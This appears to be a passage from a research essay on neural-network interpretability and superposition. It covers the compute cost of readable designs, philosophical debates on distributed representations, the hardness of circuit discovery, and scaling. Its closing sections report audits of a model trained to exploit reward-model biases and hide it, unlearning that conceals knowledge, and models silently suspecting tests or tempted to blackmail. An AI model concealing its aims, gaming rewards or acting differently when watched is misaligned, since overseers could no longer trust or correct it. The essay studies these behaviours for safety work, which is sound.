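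The informative measure is how many times more compute a readable network needs to match an ordinary one's performance. If that factor stays the same as models improve, developers can get readability by using more compute, and an opaque model is one whose developer chose not to. With a factor of ten, a company could have a readable model as good as the ordinary model it could train with a tenth of its compute. If the factor grows with capability, readable models fall further behind with every generation. Capacity pressure would then make opacity the practical default, although readable models would still be possible.

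### Softmax linear units

Anthropic's softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces the usual nonlinear function of an MLP layer with one that makes the neurons compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The function weakens any feature that the network spreads over many neurons. A signal on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, so (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25).

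Used alone, SoLU seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Larger models lost more performance. The researchers then added a layer normalisation, which rescales the whole vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. With this addition, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

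Raters spent one or two minutes on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons and 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent.

Layer normalisation also undoes some of the competition. If a vector is small because its features are spread over many neurons, rescaling makes it large again, and later layers can still use those features. One researcher checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After normalisation, its weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal, but Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU had made some features readable while hiding others in weak activations. They later lost confidence in the ratings because the raters had seen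 only strong activations.

They took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since it came when the network could overlap features again. But they had originally added the normalisation to fix problems with scale and optimisation, and the experiment can't show whether performance recovered for that reason or because features could overlap.

### Networks with almost no connections

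Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restricted the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually, until the sparsest models had about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many places.

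They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target accuracy when everything else in the network was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

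The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, single or double. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. These parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers think a person could understand them without knowing the task in advance.

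Another circuit determines whether a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors, which is a harder test of their explanation than finding a plausible label for a neuron. The full model failed to close very long nested lists correctly, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

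There are still doubts about how well the circuits describe the models. Fixing the other nodes at their averages is a lenient test, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter one, which gives those nodes values taken from other texts. A forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the models' real computations. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for interpretability that doesn't depend on finding the right circuit, reporting that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

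The design did not remove all the overlap either. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous, or that much wider models would no longer need it.

### What the missing connections cost

These models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and to run than dense models of similar ability. A team member later wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the clean circuits come "at a terrible cost".

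Much of that inefficiency comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies full blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on its other circuits. If the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip can either use its fast circuits and mostly multiply by zero, or use the slow ones. The training method also wastes computation, because it leaves many neurons inactive and calculates updates for weights that it then sets to zero.

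The team expects to reduce some of this waste but argues that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense blocks. A developer has to pay the whole cost whatever its source. But the factor of 100 to 1,000 is too high as a measure of capacity pressure, and nobody has measured how much of it would remain on ideal hardware.

Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Adding weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so this improvement has been shown only in small models.

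### Limiting active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. In each MLP layer of their five-layer model, only the $K$ most active neurons keep their values, and the rest become zero. They trained 35 versions on simple children's stories and found that the loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

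where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layer about 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

The main sparse model, with $M=32$ and $K=8$, needs eight times as many MLP neurons as an ordinary model with $M=4$ to reach the same loss. In return, descriptions of its neurons predicted with 87 percent accuracy whether those neurons would fire on new text, compared with 61 percent for the ordinary model and 50 percent for guessing.

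An ordinary model with $M=32$ had as many neurons as the sparse model but no limit on how many could be active, and it scored only 67 percent. The limit therefore accounts for most of the improvement. If a shortage of neurons were the only reason they mixed concepts, the extra width should have helped more.

A second experiment fits the toy-model account of capacity pressure better. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer did the work of roughly 150 sparse neurons, and one combined body parts, expressions of time and verbs that follow "they". Compressing a readable layer therefore produced polysemantic neurons. But the smaller layer also had no limit on how many neurons could be active, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the mixing came from the narrower width.

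### Overlapping directions known in advance

A design can also keep the overlap and make it easier to interpret. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*. Before each MLP layer, their ParityTransformer replaces the residual-stream vector with a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long fixed list. Training determines what each direction represents but doesn't change the direction itself.

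Nearly every direction in the list has entries of $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the width. To find the sign of an entry, the model writes the direction's number in binary, selects some of the digits and checks whether they contain an even or odd number of ones. It can therefore calculate a direction when needed instead of storing it. The method can produce $d^2$ directions, and no two overlap by more than

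$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d}+\frac1d$$

For a width of 2,048, that allows about 4.2 million directions with overlaps of at most 0.045.

The MLP receives only this sum, so features outside the list can't reach it by another route, as they apparently could in SoLU models. Mack and colleagues compared the listed features with those from sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models. The ParityTransformer showed almost no feature absorption, and researchers could change its answers by editing fewer features, but automated descriptions of its features were less accurate. The design also leaves the MLP's calculation dense and doesn't cover attention, where adding the same bottleneck gave less interpretable results.

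The team measured the cost at two sizes, by training ordinary models to nearly the same loss.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Training tokens, ordinary model | 2.13 billion | 3 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Both ratios multiplied | 13.8 | 8.2 |

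Mack and colleagues give a wider estimate of 8 to 14 times for the larger size. The losses don't match exactly, but the mismatch makes the factor slightly too low for the small model and slightly too high for the large one, so it can't explain why the factor fell. A bigger concern is that 3 billion tokens is very little training for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The factor could be different for models trained as long as commercial ones.

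Better engineering is much of the reason the added processing time is low. In one small version, storing and searching an ordinary learned list of directions would have made each token 16.4 times slower to process than in a dense model. Calculating the directions instead reduced this to 2.1 times.

### Mixture-of-experts and sparse attention

Mixture-of-experts models use only a few of their neurons on each token, which is roughly what the sparse designs need. Korznikov and colleagues note that such models routinely have MLP layers 8 to 64 times wider without a proportional increase in compute. They hope very sparse models could therefore be competitive, although they cite work that found the units of existing mixture-of-experts models polysemantic. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in one mixture-of-experts model had a single main function. Gao and colleagues suggest combining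 experts with sparse weights, so that a model could have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition.

Experts are less well suited to rare features. A chip has to load an expert's weights from memory, which is worthwhile only if many tokens in the batch use them, but a readable feature may occur only once in a batch. The ParityTransformer avoids this problem by calculating its directions, but none of these groups reports the computing resources needed for a standard mixture-of-experts model built to be readable.

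Other changes can be made after a model is trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training so that each attention head attends to fewer tokens. Barez and colleagues report that performance stays close to the original and conclude that many attention patterns may be redundant. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits only partly matched the original ones, so the extra training had produced a simpler way to do similar work. The method simplifies how information moves between tokens but doesn't remove overlap within each token's vector.

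Barez and colleagues also discuss Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for every connection. Researchers can plot these curves and sometimes turn them into formulas. The networks take more compute to train than ordinary MLPs, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the scale of large language models.

### A fixed price or a growing one

| Design | Cost at equal performance | Effect of size |
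|---|---|---|
| SoLU alone | 1.4 to 2 times the parameters | Cost rose |
| SoLU with layer normalisation | Almost none | Improvement in readability shrank at 50 billion parameters |
| Sparse weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Trade-off improved, but only in small models |
| Few active neurons | 8 times the MLP neurons | Tested at one depth and residual-stream width |
| Fixed directions | 8 to 14 times the training compute | Cost fell between 205 million and 1.3 billion parameters |

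The ParityTransformer gives the most direct comparison. It suggests that the penalty for making a model readable stays the same or shrinks between about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, though two sizes are not enough to establish a trend. The main evidence that the penalty grows with size comes from SoLU alone, and the problems with scale and optimisation may explain part of that growth. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 became readable without any increase in size or data, which suggests that some unreadable neurons can be fixed without a penalty.

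None of this evidence covers the leading models, which are far larger and train on far more text. Even a fixed tenfold increase in cost would deter most developers. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues thought it would be hard to persuade companies to spend millions of dollars more on a model that was no better. Models could therefore remain opaque by default on either reading.

Premise 4 holds up better as a claim about overlap than as a claim about opacity. The sparse-weight models still had some overlap despite using enormous amounts of compute, and the ParityTransformer has overlapping directions by design. But the ParityTransformer comes with a complete list of those directions, so nobody has to search for them. A defender of the premise would have to show that the compute such designs need rises steeply with capability, or that their parts become too complicated to follow.

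The second possibility is harder to rule out with existing experiments because their tasks are so simple. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models. They also accept that such models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a network with no overlap would be hard to understand.

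## Whether an overlapping code makes a network opaque in principle

Suppose premises 1 and 2 are true, so training has stored more features than the network has dimensions, in units that mix unrelated concepts. It does not yet follow that people cannot read the network. Philosophers argued over a very similar inference around 1990, when they were debating whether a network could contain beliefs.

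### Sixteen statements in four hidden units

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a small network to classify 16 statements as true ("Dogs have fur") or false ("Fish have legs"). It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the second one stood for the new fact, as a new entry would in an ordinary database.

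Ramsey and colleagues argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that can act one at a time. If Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and it makes sense to ask which one did. Ramsey and colleagues thought the same question was meaningless for their network, where every answer draws on many of the same weights. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no beliefs, but they left open whether it does.

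Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, found a gap in the argument. A network's representation of a statement may have effects of its own even if no separate part of the network represents that statement. She compares this to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in biochemistry.

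Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, offered a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the example shows that sophisticated analysis can pick out the stored information responsible for an effect. A defender of the original argument can reply that whatever acts separately in such a network is not truly distributed. But if "distributed" means "impossible to separate", seeing that a trained network's units are mixed is not enough to show that the network is distributed.

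The philosopher Andy Clark tried to do without separate parts. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark would say that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called without believing there had been a crash, but would have called without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects that this test fails when there is a backup cause. If Clouseau had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, but the train was still what convinced him. Researchers who ablate parts of a network have the same problem, since removing a part that caused a behavior may change nothing if a backup mechanism takes over.

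### How far the parallel with dictionaries goes

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their network might have a hidden code with a separate item for each statement. Such items could be spread out, just as a word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses while someone who knows the system can still erase that sentence without changing the others. They conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but said critics had to show that one was likely. Interpretability researchers have in effect taken up that challenge.

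A sparse autoencoder would not have met Ramsey and colleagues' challenge, because it describes activation vectors, and they had already rejected activation patterns as candidates for beliefs. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern lasts only as long as the input that produces it. Parameter decomposition comes closer because it describes weights, which persist. When Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the pieces of the weights that complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they changed two stored associations and left most other predictions alone. Ramsey and colleagues thought this kind of intervention made no sense. However, the result covers only a few associations in a small model, and repeated runs of the method agree only partly.

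The parallel also fails because Ramsey and colleagues were looking for whole statements, while a dictionary mostly contains concepts. Their network correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", although neither was in its training set. That suggests it had learned something cats and dogs have in common. A code made of such properties could be fully readable and still have no item for "Dogs have fur".

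Researchers of the time also had doubts similar to today's doubts about dictionaries. They grouped the hidden vectors of trained networks into clusters, which often matched linguistic categories and seemed to connect symbols with the network's numbers. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) reconsidered this in light of Finch and Chater's work, which had obtained such categories from the statistics of language. A sensible cluster may reflect the text more than the network, as may a good interpretability score on a random transformer.

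### Three ways to be unreadable

"Opaque in principle" could mean any of the following.

- No single unit is readable by itself.
- No readable decomposition exists, however people choose the parts.
- A readable decomposition exists, but it is too large for a person to grasp.

Superposition supports the claim about single units, because two overlapping directions must share at least one coordinate. Even for that claim, the support is limited, since most neurons in recent models seem to have one main function.

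Overlap alone does not support the claim that a network has no readable decomposition. One counterexample is the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Its neurons are polysemantic, but a few lines describe almost everything they do. Anyone who thinks language models are different has to identify a property other than overlap that rules out a readable decomposition.

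Overlap makes a decomposition somewhat more likely to be too large, because it creates connections between unrelated features, and a reader has to recognise these connections and set them aside. But a network with no overlap can also have too many parts.

### Compression and encryption

The difference between a compressed file and an encrypted one shows why mixed units alone do not settle the matter. Take a message written with four letters and a code that gives the commonest letter the shortest sequence of digits: A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. The message BADACAB becomes

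$$1001110110010$$

A computer stores this in bytes of eight digits. The first byte, 10011101, contains B, A, D, A and the beginning of C. Someone who studied the bytes one at a time would find all or part of several letters in each. But anyone with the four-line list can read the message from left to right without ambiguity.

Someone could then encrypt the message by tossing a coin for each of its thirteen digits, flipping the digit if the coin lands heads, and keeping the list of flips secret. Without that list, the encrypted message gives no information about the original digits, so no analysis of it, however clever, can recover them.

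A network has no secret list for decoding its features. The next layer has to use the features in an activation vector, and it has only that vector and its own weights to work with. A researcher with a copy of the network has both. Superposition is therefore much closer to lossy compression than to encryption. Interference destroys some detail, but nothing in the toy models' training rewards hiding a feature from an observer.

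Having a program's complete code does not guarantee that you can understand it, because cryptographers can deliberately write programs that run normally but are hard to analyze. A network could contain such a program, but limited capacity is no reason to expect one.

The comparison with a compressed file also shows other obstacles a reader might face. The decompressed file might contain an enormous library. The reader might have no description of the file's format and be unable to work one out in a reasonable time. Or the text might be in a language the reader does not know. Each obstacle has a counterpart in arguments about neural networks, and each supports premise 3 better than overlap does.

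### Too many parts

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, and that researchers should not expect to reduce them to mechanisms simple enough for a person to follow. Even reading the labels for all 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, at five seconds per label. Checking every possible connection between two dictionaries of that size, at the same speed and without a break, would take more than 180 million years.

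A single prediction involves far fewer latents and connections. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so two such layers would have at most about 90,000 connections between active latents. A person could read through them all, though it would still take 125 hours.

People also rarely understand a large system by examining every part of it. An engineer can predict the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual molecules, because pressure depends on averages and the remaining details make almost no difference. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach to neural networks, using methods physicists developed to describe one system at several scales. An SAE's "scientist" latent may split into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer in a larger dictionary, and the paper treats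 this as a change of resolution, like the separation of detail in physics. The aim is to choose a resolution and prove a limit on how much the discarded detail can affect the result.

This is a research agenda, and the proofs do not exist yet. The argument from size depends on whether such proofs are possible. If small details often add up to large changes in behaviour, a short description will be wrong too often to be useful. The 150 subcomponents behind a single pronoun still left out part of the computation, which suggests that this may happen. Even then, the obstacle would be the amount of relevant detail, and Søgaard's giant decision tree has the same problem with no overlapping concepts.

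### Circuits that are hard to find

A network may have a short explanation that would take too much computation to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this possibility for multi-layer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. One task they considered is finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one input. They proved that this task is *NP-hard*, which means that a method whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size could be used to solve many well-known problems similarly fast. Nobody has found a method that fast for any of those problems.

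The proof reduces the clique problem, which is NP-hard, to the problem of finding a small circuit in a network. The clique problem is to decide whether a group includes a given number of people who all know one another. Suppose the group is the guests at a party and the number is four. The network has an input neuron, an output neuron, a neuron for each guest and a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other. All the guest neurons are on, a pair neuron fires only if both its guests' neurons are present, and the output neuron fires if at least six pair neurons do. A circuit of twelve neurons that still makes the output fire needs the input neuron, the output neuron and six pair neurons, which leaves room for only four guest neurons. Four guests form only six pairs, so such a circuit exists exactly when four guests all know one another.

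Every neuron in that network has a plain meaning. The difficulty comes from the number of possible combinations of neurons, and would exist even without superposition. It applies to any search, whether by a human or a machine, so it is not specific to human limits.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many such problems are also hard to solve approximately, and that keeping the network shallow does not make them easy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) covers the problem of finding the smallest set of input values that fixes a network's output. This appears to be harder still, because checking even one candidate means considering every way of filling in the other inputs. In *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, Sharma and Srivastava (2020) prove a stronger result about finding the neurons that a behaviour depends on, but their proof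 works by showing that just simulating their circuits is that hard. A single pass through a transformer is easy to simulate, so the proof does not carry over to it.

The basic results of Adolfi and colleagues assume that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. Their results about shallow networks and other restricted cases assume a separate conjecture, that two classes of problems called FPT and W[1] differ. None of their proofs assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. AI systems refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis would have implied that FPT and W[1] differ, so its refutation removes one reason to believe that conjecture without showing that it is false.

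These theorems describe the worst case, so it is less clear how much they matter in practice. Training a network to the lowest possible loss is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet people train useful networks every day. Adolfi and colleagues reply that experiments suggest real networks are not much easier to analyze than the worst case, since existing methods often find circuits that conflict with one another or fail to match the model.

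They also show that slightly less ambitious searches are easy. A *quasi-minimal* circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it, though it may also contain unnecessary ones. One can find such a circuit by removing neurons in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron breaks the behaviour. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among 100,000 neurons in about 17 tests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise develops automated searches with provable guarantees for circuits that meet weaker standards of minimality. Unnecessary neurons make a circuit less tidy, but they do not by themselves make it unreadable.

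### Concepts that people lack

Finally, a dictionary might separate the features correctly without anyone understanding them. Florian Boge argued in 2022 that deep learning could open a gap between discovery and explanation, because scientists might need new concepts to understand what a model had found. His argument is the most direct support for premise 3 because it concerns what the parts mean.

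However, people who lack a concept may still be able to learn it. Chemists had no concept of an isotope until the 1910s, and students now learn it at school. Nobody had a label for an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to foxes, flames and jets of water, but "V shape" is easy to understand once someone proposes it. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, people who saw only example images, without labels, recognised what activated a direction more than 80 percent of the time.

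To show essential opacity, researchers would have to identify a direction that reappears in repeated training runs and clearly affects the model's behaviour, then fail to teach people to predict when it is active, even with many examples and plenty of time. An unlabelled latent is not enough, since it may result from a bad dictionary. The direction would not have to overlap with any other, because a concept that people could never learn would be just as mysterious if it had its own neuron.

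### Human nature or present instruments

Humphreys made essential opacity depend on the knower's nature, so whether any of this amounts to essential opacity depends on who the knower is. A human being with a computer can learn things that a human being alone cannot. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) accepted that computer simulations are essentially opaque but argued that people can still trust them because they are reliable. Carlos Zednik, in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, considered the relevant limits practical. Beisbart proposed that a method is more opaque the harder it is for people to know and understand why its results come about.

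If the knower is one person with pencil and paper, a large language model is essentially opaque, but so is a spreadsheet with ten million rows. On this reading, the conclusion is true, but it doesn't depend on any of the four premises and isn't specific to neural networks.

If the knower is a team with computers, whether a network is opaque depends much more on what the team's instruments provide. Biologists know a great deal about bacteria, which nobody can see unaided, because they can test what a microscope shows them. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to describe neurons, and a person could check any of those descriptions against new text. If a machine's only output were a verdict that a network was safe, with reasons no person could check, the network would remain as opaque as before. Beisbart's proposal handles these cases better than a fixed threshold does, because it allows an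 instrument to reduce opacity without removing it. On his view, though, "intrinsically opaque" would have to mean that the difficulty never falls below some level, and overlap does not show that such a level exists.

### Who defends the full argument

None of the writers discussed here asserts all four premises. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman come closest but do not assert premise 4, and those who call the opacity of large models structural mostly base this on scale. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, claim that an "intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness" remains after many other obstacles to understanding a circuit are removed. Their claim is about how much computation a search requires, and they make it in a debate on how to study minds.

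The four-premise argument therefore combines positions that different people hold for different reasons. A defender could repair it by basing premise 3 on size, hardness or missing concepts. But each repair would apply equally to a network whose features did not overlap, so premises 1 and 2 would be unnecessary.

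## What each answer means for highly capable models

More capable models usually have wider layers, which gives them more room for features, but they also learn more features. Their features are more crowded only if the number of features grows faster than the room for them.

### Overlap and the benefits of size

The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size, a pattern called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, suggest that overlap helps explain it. They trained a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder in which some features occur more often than others. They varied its width $m$ and used weight decay to control how many features it stored. Strong weight decay made the network drop rare features, while a reversed version, which pulls every direction towards length 1, made it keep nearly all features.

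If the network stores only the $m$ commonest features, its loss comes from the ones it drops. With feature values spread evenly between 0 and 2, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac43\sum_{i>m}p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th commonest feature. If there are very many features and $p_i$ falls as $i^{-1.2}$, doubling the width removes only about 13 percent of this loss. If the network instead stores every feature, the loss comes from interference, which grows with the square of the overlaps. Many evenly spread directions have an average squared overlap of about $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model this held for very different patterns of frequency. The loss fell even faster when a few features were far more common than the rest.

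Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They also fitted the models' losses with

$$L=\frac{C}{m^{a}}+L_0$$

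where $L_0$ is the part that doesn't depend on size. The best fit was $a=0.91\pm0.04$, close to the predicted value of 1.

The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so that result doesn't show that training arranged the tokens in a particular way. Tens of thousands of token vectors have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, whether or not concepts overlap elsewhere in the model. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in the layers. They can only argue that this part probably falls at a similar rate.

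In their toy model, loss was roughly proportional to the number of features active at once, which suggests that a network with twice the width and twice as many active features would have about as much interference as before. The fit to language models doesn't show how fast the number of active features grows with model size. Liu and colleagues also observe that developers seem to expand models beyond 70 billion parameters mainly by adding layers. That would make crowding in the residual stream worse, because more layers would write to the same number of dimensions.

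One proposal is to encourage superposition during training so that smaller models can match larger ones. If this works, developers will have a commercial reason to increase superposition, whereas the designs that make superposed features readable have mostly required extra compute.

### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts

A capable model might also be hard to read because it uses concepts people don't have. The networks studied so far give some reason to expect familiar concepts. The image networks that Longon, Klindt and Khosla studied usually looked more alike, and more like brain recordings, once their features were separated. The finer car neurons in Cammarata's larger versions of InceptionV1 match distinctions that a person learning about cars would make. Language models also learn mostly from text that people wrote, so the distinctions people make help the models predict it.

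But two networks could arrive at the same unfamiliar concept, so similarity between networks doesn't establish similarity to people. Labels are also biased towards familiar concepts, because a person or language model describing a neuron will choose the nearest available words. An easy test may not reveal that the resulting label is imprecise.

The evidence so far favours shared concepts, but most of it comes from image classifiers and ordinary text. It is weak evidence about a system that outperforms experts in some field, where distinctions that experts have missed would be most useful.

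### What finding the parts would allow

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically to open the black box of neural networks and understand all its pieces. Understanding them all would be valuable for safety because behavioural tests cover only the inputs someone tries. A model could pass every test and still act dangerously when given a rare trigger. Researchers with a complete account of the model's parts and their effects could look for such a trigger without having to guess it.

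Even a complete list of a model's parts would not be enough to rule out deception. A chess program can follow the rule for knights without having a feature for it. Similarly, a model could deceive people without a feature for deception, by combining ordinary knowledge of what they believe with an ordinary ability to write. Researchers would have to show that no combination of parts produces deception, which is a much larger task than checking that no part is labeled "deception".

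If researchers can recover only some of the parts, they can find problems but can't certify that there are none. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a dangerous hidden aim, and an audit finds such an aim 60 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches six models, and four of the 94 that pass are still dangerous, so passing lowers the risk from 10 percent to about 4 percent. Repeating the audit helps less if the tool misses the same features each time. Larger sparse autoencoders, for example, tend to miss the same "dark matter" that smaller ones miss.

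The parts of a model that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses could matter more in a more capable model. Inserting an SAE can undo most of the benefit of a model's training compute, usually more than 90 or even 99 percent of it according to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). If the missing parts include the abilities that set the stronger model apart, researchers would be studying something closer to its weaker predecessor.

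### Readable neurons in large numbers

If most neurons are readable, the main problem is how many there are. Neuronpedia (2026), an online catalogue of the insides of models, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models in November, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for a single token. People will have to leave most of the reading to AI systems and check samples of their work. testingthewaters points out that outsiders also can't tell whether the results apply to commercial models with unpublished designs, but expects that at least some of the results do.

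A safety monitor may need only a few of these neurons. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons from descriptions of what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers, so a developer who already has good labelled examples is better off training a classifier. The neurons are more useful for a danger that nobody has collected examples of, because they need no training or labels.

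Studying individual neurons also helps with auditing models that have been trained further. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in such a model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They found that further training reuses functions the neurons already had, so a catalogue of the original model's neurons should remain partly valid.

In another test, they examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the models' answers could easily miss this.

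### Descriptions without a dictionary

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) describe a whole activation vector in words, without searching for feature directions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation vector $h$ into a few short paragraphs. The second receives only those paragraphs and produces a reconstruction $\hat h$ of the vector. Reinforcement learning rewards text that makes $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ small.

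This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, which gave the text a sensible form. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activation vectors.

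One of them helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

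A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which are the models that score answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this. An AI agent had to discover why the model did odd things such as putting chocolate in recipes.

Agents with an NLA could find the underlying cause without seeing any of the training data. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have known biases, which connects the chocolate habit to the others.

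Several details limit this result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't have that hint. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well without the NLA.

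The team also used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They read descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. But in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA descriptions showed less suspicion than the model expressed openly, so a low flag rate doesn't show that suspicion is absent.

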